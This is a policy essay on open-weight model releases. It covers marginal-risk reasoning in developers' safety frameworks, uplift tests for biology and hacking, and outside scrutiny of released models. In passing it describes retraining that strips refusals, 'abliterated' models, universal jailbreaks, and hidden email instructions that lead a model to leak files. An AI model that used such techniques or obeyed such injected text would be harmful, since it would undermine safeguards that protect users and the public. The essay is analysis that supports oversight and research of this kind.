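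OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "net new" criterion nearly identical to the one in Meta's earlier framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence. OpenAI uses a firmer baseline, however, giving 2021 as an example date for the existing tools. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so later releases cannot make that threshold harder to reach.

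### A limit that every release passes

An invented example shows how much the baseline date matters. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts at an attack succeed without AI, a framework forbids any release that adds more than 3 percentage points to that rate, and each new model adds 2.

| Release | Success rate afterward | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 2 points, passes | 2 points, passes |
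| Second | 14% | 2 points, passes | 4 points, fails |
| Third | 16% | 2 points, passes | 6 points, fails |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points, passes | 8 points, fails |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points, passes | 10 points, fails |

Both columns describe the same models and attacks. Every model passes the developer's rule when it is compared with its predecessor, even though attackers' success doubles over five releases. The second release fails when it is compared with the fixed baseline, so the developer must add safeguards or hold it back.

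Small increases in risk can go unnoticed and accumulate, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" effect. They report that the Frontier Model Forum itself has warned of "risk creep" from companies' use of marginal risk. European transport regulators, by contrast, apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. AI developers who compare themselves with rivals are more likely to choose the least careful ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline asking a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

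### The rival who will publish anyway

Defenders also count releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose that a type of attack happens 12 times a year if a model's weights are public and 3 times a year if the developer offers only controlled access. Suppose also that a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months. If the developer releases the weights now, there will be 4 attacks in the next four months instead of 1. After that the rate is the same either way, so releasing now adds 3 attacks.

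With no rival, releasing would add 9 attacks in the first year, so the rival's plans cut the harm due to this developer by two thirds. A critic who ignores the rival overstates what withholding would achieve. But releasing still adds 3 attacks, and the expected number is higher if the rival's release is uncertain. If there is only an even chance that the rival publishes in four months, and otherwise it publishes nothing that year, the expected addition is 6.

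The reasoning breaks down when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies have equivalent models, and each is convinced that the other will publish tomorrow. Each calculates that publishing first adds only one day of open access, or about 0.02 attacks, so both publish. There are then 12 attacks that year instead of 3, but the two companies' estimates together account for only about 0.05 of the extra 9. Their arithmetic was correct, but each treated the other's decision as fixed when it was partly a response to its own.

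Kapoor and colleagues list coordination between developers as something their method cannot provide. A framework could help because it is a public promise that rivals can read. If two rival companies each promised to count the other's model only after its weights were available for download, neither could use the other's expected release as a reason to go first. A third company that had made no such promise could still go first, but the other two would then be responding to an actual release.

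### Closed developers do it too

Companies that sell closed models also refer to rivals' conduct in their frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks in October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They included Meta because version 1 of its framework rated a model by whether it would "uniquely enable" an attack.

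In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its baseline for how much protection a dangerous model needs can change with what other developers release.

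Anthropic's position has loosened in stages. According to Williams and colleagues, its 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press for regulation in the United States. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the July revision keeps.

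GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's reasoning as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone may let less responsible ones take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that the old policy easily gave the impression of being binding, and he held Anthropic responsible for that. A commenter on the same announcement replied that a promise conditional on rivals' behavior is drastically different from an unconditional one, and that the old text read as unconditional. The commenter's argument is stronger. A company can always rewrite its policy, but readers learn much less from a promise if its exceptions appear only when the company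 uses them.

These clauses weaken one criticism of open-weight developers, because anyone who objects to Meta's use of competitors as a baseline has to object to the same practice at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the fact that closed companies do this too doesn't justify Meta's own framework.

The comparison also makes open release look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, a closed developer that relaxes its safeguards can restore them the following week, but an open-weight developer that releases a model because it misjudged its rivals cannot recall the weights. Second, under these clauses, one company's open release can become another's reason to require less protection. Williams and colleagues report that under its framework, Microsoft considers "currently available open-weights models" when judging how much risk its own models add. This effect on other companies' safeguards belongs in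 the marginal risk of the release, but the usual calculation leaves it out because it compares one model with what attackers already have.

### Answering the shifting-baseline objection

Defenders have several answers to the complaint that a moving baseline lets everything through.

They can say that a fixed baseline holds a developer responsible for risk that others added. If one developer released the first model in the table and another released the next, the second developer caused 2 points of added success but would be held responsible for 4. This objection is right when the developers are different, but it fails when one company made both releases, because its own earlier model moved the baseline. A fair rule could add up the risk from a developer's own releases since a fixed date and leave out the risk from others' releases.

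Defenders of light frameworks can also say that an old baseline eventually becomes unreasonable. If powerful open models are widely available in 2030, a rule that compares new ones with the tools of 2021 would forbid releases that add no risk. This is a good reason to update the baseline occasionally, but not automatically with every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become ad hoc. The same is true of baselines, because a company that chooses its comparison after seeing the test results can usually find one that its model passes.

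Improved defenses provide a better answer. Suppose that in the invented example defenders learn enough between releases to cut attackers' success rate by 2 points each time. The rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, falls to 10, and rises to 12 again, so the second release passes even against the fixed baseline. In their fifth step, Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to consider such improvements. A fixed baseline therefore need not block progress, but it requires the developer to show that defenses have kept up, which a moving baseline does not.

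OpenAI's conditions offer another answer by requiring a public admission and a level of protection above the rival's. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet them reliably. A developer would have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. This objection is weaker when the rival's model is open, because anyone can download and test it. Their other objections apply to open and closed models alike. Two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either does alone, and accidents increase with the number of users. Above all, one careless developer can give every other company a reason to lower its safeguards at the same time, and the conditions would let them all drop to slightly above that developer's level, which is a low standard.

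The remaining answer, which Anthropic gives, is that restraint by one company achieves little. This may be true, but it supports a law binding every developer more than it supports light rules. Under such a law, a company could no longer point to less restrained rivals, at least within its own country. A defender who says "someone else will publish it anyway" but opposes any rule that would prevent this needs a further argument, usually that the rival is in China and beyond the law's reach. The dispute is then a factual one about how soon a comparable foreign model will appear.

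### Does it answer the charge?

Even if the marginal-risk argument is entirely true, it does not make any of Meta's commitments more binding. It assumes that most releases will go ahead and offers a justification for them. That justification is serious, and it succeeds against critics who would withhold a model merely because it can do something dangerous.

The case for measuring added risk doesn't justify letting the developer choose the baseline and the limit. Critics object that if a company may compare each model with the last one and decide afterward how much added risk is too much, its framework cannot stop a release unless the company wants it to. To answer them, the developer would have to write into its framework a dated baseline, a limit on the total risk added since that date, and a rule that a rival's model counts toward the baseline only once people can download it. Meta's "net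 new" criterion provides part of the baseline, but Meta has no limit on the total and no rule about rivals' future releases.

The argument can even support caution. In the example of the rival who publishes in four months, the developer could offer the model through controlled access until then and release the weights when the rival does. This would avoid 3 attacks but delay the benefits of openness by four months. A defender who thinks the delay would be worse than the attacks should say how much those four months of benefits are worth.

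## What tests of added risk have found

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can check how much risk the release would add. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and published its method and results. Since then, government testers, research groups and a rival company have examined later open models, and another team has measured how much AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. The 2025 tests support the marginal-risk defense fairly well, but the cybersecurity tests from the summer of 2026 support it much less.

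### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would modify the released model. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking.

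Retraining easily removed the model's refusals. The model then complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. The US standards agency NIST (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), report the same weakness in open models generally. A high refusal rate at release is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe.

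For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three leading open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
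| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The retrained model beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance on the long written answers, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web access.

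Retraining the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking exercises raised its score on harder, professional ones by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require an attacker to chain several steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Meta's current cyber rule uses the same percentage but allows only ten attempts, so the model would be far below the trigger on exercises of that difficulty.

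OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas, so a model that generally did worse than o3 was presumably below it too. Other open models already did nearly as well in biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They wrote that their findings, along with threat models and safeguards, contributed to the decision to release.

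The comparisons are biased in both directions. The researchers used a version of o3 that never refuses, which outsiders couldn't obtain, to approximate what attackers could get by tricking the public one. If the public o3's safeguards stopped some attackers, the comparison made the release look safer than it was. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They also acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

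A test like this is most useful when the model is far from the threshold, as gpt-oss was in hacking. The margin was smaller in biology. OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before, and the case for releasing gpt-oss depended partly on the judgment that o3, which gpt-oss nearly matched, was still below the High threshold.

The study sets a precedent for developers to attack their own models before release, on the assumption that users will retrain them, and to publish what they find. Meta now promises something similar in its framework. The study's conclusion doesn't apply to later models. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk add up. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

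### From gpt-oss to GLM-5.3

Open models have become much better at hacking since then. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on a simulated corporate network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and stalled after step 11. AISI's network was different from the ones gpt-oss failed to break into, and it had no active defenders, but an open model could now carry out a substantial part of an attack unaided.

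In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find software flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks, as Kumari reports. Some of the American models in that comparison were available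 only to vetted users.

Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. One used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built from 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent), compared with 56 of 410 (14 percent) for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Chance alone could easily explain a difference that small.

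The other benchmark was Anthropic's own, a set of 100 tasks in which the model tries to take full control of a running program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 percent and Mythos Preview at 6 percent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. Kumari adds that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also solved none.

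The existing open models' scores of zero matter more to the defense than the near tie with Mythos. Comparing a release with existing open models usually makes it look safest, but GLM-5.3 seems to add something new even by that comparison. The evidence is thin, since there were only four successes in 100 and a competitor designed the test. Still, a marginal-risk assessment should look for this kind of result, and it counts against the release.

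Anthropic also had researchers work alongside GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit over about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. Its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, did similar work on already public flaws for $20.40 in usage fees. These demonstrations show that the models can do this work, but without a comparison group using other tools, they don't measure how much time or skill the models saved.

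Outsiders have also removed GLM-5.3's safeguards quickly and cheaply.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, which is a good reason to want other evidence. Tom's Hardware openly speculated that the report may reflect growing hostility to open models among closed companies that are losing customers to them. Anthropic said its findings on capability broadly matched those of CAISI, although CAISI is a US government body and may have its own reasons to scrutinize a Chinese model. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

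Other testers' results therefore support the claim that GLM-5.3 is highly capable at hacking. Anthropic's claim that the same simple attacks failed against its own safeguarded models has less independent support, and it is the claim that benefits Anthropic most. It also directly affects estimates of marginal risk, which would be much smaller if attackers could get the same help from Claude.

Tom's Hardware also doubted that ordinary criminals could afford to run GLM-5.3 privately. It estimated that generating 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on eight rented chips would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. That assumes the chips handle one request at a time, which is far less efficient than a shared server. AISI estimated that a run of the same size on GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices. But a hosted service can see what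 its customers ask, so an attacker who wants privacy pays more. That obstacle may not last, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the most advanced models within a year or less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders and critics both rely on estimates of how many months open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long the best open models take to reach a score closed ones have already reached. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking alone. AISI matched open models with closed models that performed similarly on its own cyber tests and compared their release dates. CAISI had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind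 in the AI race*.

| Who measured | When | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
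| CAISI | September 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ by two or three months, probably in part because they used different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be training to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. A developer that relies on public scores to claim that its model is nearly level with closed ones may be overstating both the model's abilities and its risks.

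A short lag helps the marginal-risk defense because it makes it more plausible that a rival will publish a similar model anyway, in which case withholding a model probably delays attackers only briefly. The lead in hacking among open-weight models passed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 in about three months.

The lag compares open models with closed ones, but the harm from releasing GLM-5.3 depends on how soon another *open* model would have matched it. The best existing alternative, Kimi K3, had solved none of the tasks on Anthropic's harder benchmark. A rival might have needed more or less than four months to catch up. A developer making this argument should estimate the date of the next comparable open release, which is harder than quoting a published lag.

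A short lag weakens the defense of light frameworks because defenders have less time to prepare. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If defenders need six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, an open model of similar strength released after ten months adds little risk, because most of the flaws are gone. If it is released after four months, attackers have two months to exploit whatever remains. By AISI's measurements, the lag has moved from the first situation toward the second.

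A defender of light frameworks therefore can't argue that a short lag makes restraint futile and also assume that society has had plenty of time to adapt, unless cyber defenders repair flaws faster than open models catch up. AISI also warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By September, Anthropic was reporting that an open model had come close to Mythos on two benchmarks.

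The lag also affects how long OpenAI's conclusion about biology could hold. OpenAI treated a closed model as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months in general capability, the best of them would have reached a similar overall level between late 2025 and early 2026. General capability is a rough guide to ability in biology, and AISI cautions against extending its cyber results to other fields. But a developer releasing a leading open model now can't assume that the model is below the High threshold in biology, as OpenAI reasonably could with gpt-oss.

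### The laboratory trial

Biology benchmarks test what a model knows, but making a virus also requires handling cells and equipment, where a model may be much less useful. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the ordinary internet, including YouTube and Wikipedia. The 77 in the other could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

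The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Taken at face value, AI did not help, but with only nine successes in total, the estimate is very uncertain. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's 6.6 percent, or raising it to about 17 percent.

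Other results lean toward a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

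The models seem to have failed because they often proposed the wrong genetic sequences or materials, although they gave usable instructions for routine procedures. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

The trial is a better test of real danger than any benchmark, and its main result supports developers who say that benchmark scores exaggerate biological risk. The trial tested only closed models, but it also bears on open ones, because a model without its filters is roughly what an attacker gets from open weights. It compared using AI with using the internet without AI, so it measured everything that AI adds rather than what one release adds. Another open model of the same strength would presumably add less.

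Whether the trial places mid-2025 models below a threshold depends on how much help the threshold allows, and some thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level in biology, don't give a number. The models almost certainly gave beginners less than a tenfold improvement, but the trial's results don't rule out a doubling, because both of its intervals include one. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many participants in total as the trial had.

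The finding may also not hold for later models, which may make fewer of the errors that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues call for more physical testing as models improve and people get better at using them. A developer that cites the trial for a 2026 model therefore has to show that its model is no more useful in a laboratory than the ones the participants had.

### Developers that do not test

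Some developers can rely on the marginal-risk defense without a study of this size. If a small model is weaker across the board than one whose weights are already public, its release is unlikely to help attackers, and ordinary benchmark results are enough to make the case. Wallace and colleagues found support for this in hacking, where general weakness limited gpt-oss even after special training. This does not hold for developers that have trained their models for a risky skill, as Z.ai did, because general scores may hide an unusual strength.

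For one of the most capable open-weight models, the defense of a light safety framework depends on measuring how much risk the model adds. A developer can't measure this without testing its own model, retrained as an attacker would retrain it. Earlier studies of other models can't replace that test, and neither can a lack of published evidence of harm, which may only mean that nobody has looked.

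Outsiders can do some of this testing, as CAISI and AISI have. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were public, when the findings could help defenders prepare but could no longer affect the release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and scheduled the weights for July 27, and the two institutes published their preliminary assessment in between. Moonshot could have acted on it, though eleven days is little time for a full study, and a company that has already announced a date is under pressure to keep it.

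Testing also doesn't set a limit on added risk. Wallace and colleagues called gpt-oss's added risk small but did not say how large an increase would have been too much. If gpt-oss had been ten points ahead of every other open model in biology, readers could not have determined from the study whether OpenAI should still release it. OpenAI's High threshold would have settled the question only if the model had crossed it.

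## What outsiders can find and correct after release

Outsiders can usually test an open model only after its developer releases it, but defenders of openness point out that many people can then do so. Meta writes in its current framework that when it opens a model, "it is also possible for the broader community to independently inspect and assess" the model's capabilities. Meta expects this to improve risk evaluation in general and to increase public understanding of AI and trust in it.

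The strongest version of the argument is that a company's own testers are few, tend to share assumptions and work for managers who want to release the model. Outsiders have other skills and no stake in the release. If the model is closed, they have to test it through the company's service, where filters may block their tests, and the company may close their accounts or replace the model before anyone can repeat a result. If they have the weights, they can run the model privately, remove its refusals, retrain it and study its inner workings, and someone else can repeat the test on an identical file a year later. A light framework may then be enough, because the public no longer has to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

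Correcting a fault through outside testing takes several steps. The developer publishes the weights, outsiders test the model and report the fault to someone who can act on it, and someone corrects it. Open weights help a great deal with testing but very little with correction.

### Who tests, and how often

In 2026 SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' frameworks, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of them and that SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

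So outsiders tested the open model fully and the closed one only in part, which is consistent with the scrutiny argument. But SaferAI could finish its tests of GLM-5.2 because the model didn't refuse, and a closed model that refused nothing would have been just as easy to test. Open weights matter more when a model does refuse, since testers can remove the refusals. The refusals that blocked SaferAI would presumably also block many attackers who use the same service. The developer of a closed model can lift them for chosen testers, as three companies did for the laboratory trial with beginners, but the developer then decides who can test the model.

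Other outsiders tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai released it on June 16, and by June 25 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had published evaluations, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8. The security firm Irregular ran the model on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which it could not have done with a closed model.

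| Tester | What it examined | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Graphistry and Semgrep | Security investigations and finding software flaws | About level with leading American models |
| CAISI | General ability, hacking, security as an agent, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking |
| AISI | Hacking | Similar to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| Irregular | Hacking, from short tasks to open-ended research on real targets | Strongest on the short tasks, including three that needed several steps |
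| SaferAI | Hacking and biology | No refusals |

That is a lot of attention for one model, and it gave the public information that Z.ai had not provided. But CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out, so it was bound to attract testers.

Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders evaluate open models compared with closed ones. The closest evidence is a remark in Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh, which believed it was the first to publish on the safety of those three models. Superagent.sh has an interest in claiming to be first, and CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, though it mainly tested what the model could do, not how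 well it resisted misuse. The Ubicloud study found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three models, especially against automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

Less prominent models probably get much less scrutiny. Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models, and there is no sign that outsiders have tested most of the rest. The largest models are also expensive to inspect. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, more than twenty times what a top consumer graphics card holds. Anyone may download such a model, but most of the people who can study it in depth are at companies, universities and government institutes with their own servers.

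A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. Z.ai did not respond to Axios about the June evaluations or to TechCrunch's later questions about GLM-5.2, so outsiders could not tell whether it had read the results. Other experts also need enough detail to check a finding. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that keeping tests for dangerous abilities secret may prevent harmful information from spreading, but makes it harder to verify the tests' quality or compare their results. The same tradeoff applies to outside testers as much as to developers.

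### Correcting a fault

Much of the scrutiny argument's appeal comes from open-source software, where anyone can read a program's code. When someone finds a security flaw, a maintainer fixes the code, other programmers check the change, and the project publishes a new version. Many computers install it automatically. Some owners never update, but they have good reason to do so because the flaw exposes their own systems.

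A developer can't repair a model this way, because the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers together rather than on a few readable lines. The developer has to train the model further, test it again and hope the fault is gone and no other has appeared. It can then publish a corrected file, but the old copies keep working.

Old copies of software also stay in circulation. The more important difference between software and models is who wants the correction. A company with a vulnerable web server wants the patch because it would be the victim of an attack. A criminal who uses a model to write malware wants to keep the version that complies, so the corrected model reaches the people who were never going to misuse it.

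Outsiders modify open models, often to remove protections. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open models. Better refusals in a later version would not help, because users can remove those too.

Correction after release can work for faults that harm the user. Suppose a company uses an open model to read its email, and researchers discover that instructions hidden in a message can make the model leak files. The company will want the corrected version as soon as it is available. Meta's framework covers one risk that is partly of this kind, loss of control, since most people would rather not run a system that evades its monitors. The frameworks' chemical, biological and cyber rules mainly address deliberate misuse, where the user doesn't want the correction.

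Outsiders find faults in closed models too, so outside scrutiny doesn't require open weights. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals across many kinds of request. According to The Next Web, Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them that worked on two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. So hosted safeguards are far from secure, but a closed developer that learns of a jailbreak can choose to block it for every user.

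Developers have begun to publish protective tools for open models. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, but it helps only users who choose to run it.

### What a finding can still change

Outsiders' findings about a released model can influence the next one. Meta promises that, before deploying a model, it will consider evaluations of "other relevant models" and incidents involving them, which should include outsiders' results on its earlier releases. It also promises to update its published assessment promptly if new circumstances materially change its view of a model's risk. This is the closest Meta's framework comes to a duty that an outsider could trigger after release, but it only requires Meta to revise a report, and the weights stay public.

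In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, the larger open model that Zuckerberg had promised. Its model card, quoted in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, mentions extra safety training to make the model more robust against misuse without outside guardrails. Findings about earlier open models could well lead a developer to add such training, but the card doesn't attribute it to any particular finding.

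Findings can also help people prepare. A security team that knows what an open model can do may fix the flaws the model would find, and buyers can choose more carefully. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* advised companies to use GLM-5.2 for code review under human supervision, not as a replacement for Claude Mythos. But warnings can arrive late, and they help less when people are slow to respond. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after attackers could download it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, many hospitals would respond late even to a prompt warning.

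Regulators may also decide to review open models. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web. Repeated findings that open models are only months behind closed ones give officials a reason to extend it. U.S. officials have less influence over Z.ai, because they can restrict trade but can't order a Chinese company to test its next model.

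### Open weights and open records

Meta describes weights, research papers and safety reports together as forms of transparency, but outsiders learn different things from each. They can use the weights to find out what a model does. They need the training data to learn why the model behaves that way, or whether the developer removed dangerous material. They need the developer's test methods to judge whether it looked hard enough for dangerous abilities, and its reasons for release to judge whether it followed its own framework.

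Two cases show that outsiders may be unable to tell from a model's weights how it was trained. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a "distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers, but they could not settle the question even though they had the model. When Muse Spark Open came out, many observers suspected that safety training had damaged it, because Meta had already released a newer version of Muse Spark. Lambert inferred from the scores and an earlier remark by a Meta executive that the open model was probably version 1.2 with safety training added, which would mean a loss of only one point on a general index of ability.

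Stanford researchers have measured this wider kind of openness since 2023. Their index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main AI models and what effects those models have. The table gives December 2025 scores for four open-weight developers, from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and Stanford University (2025). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models and who prepared the report on each.

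| Developer | Model | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 95 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index researchers | 26 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that open developers were more transparent on average than closed ones, but their scores vary widely. IBM and AI21 Labs, a smaller open developer, average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which the index calls among the most influential open developers, average 30. The published figures imply that the other eight companies, mostly closed, average about 35, so DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose slightly less than that group even though they publish their weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also concludes that openness doesn't guarantee transparency.

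The scores are limited evidence about safety frameworks. They include subjects such as energy use, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, but the researchers had also changed the criteria and made them harder. The scores also predate version 2 of Meta's framework. If Meta publishes the preparedness reports it now promises, its score on test methods and reasons should improve. IBM's score of 95 at least shows that a company can publish its weights and nearly everything else the index covers.

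### Whether scrutiny binds the developer

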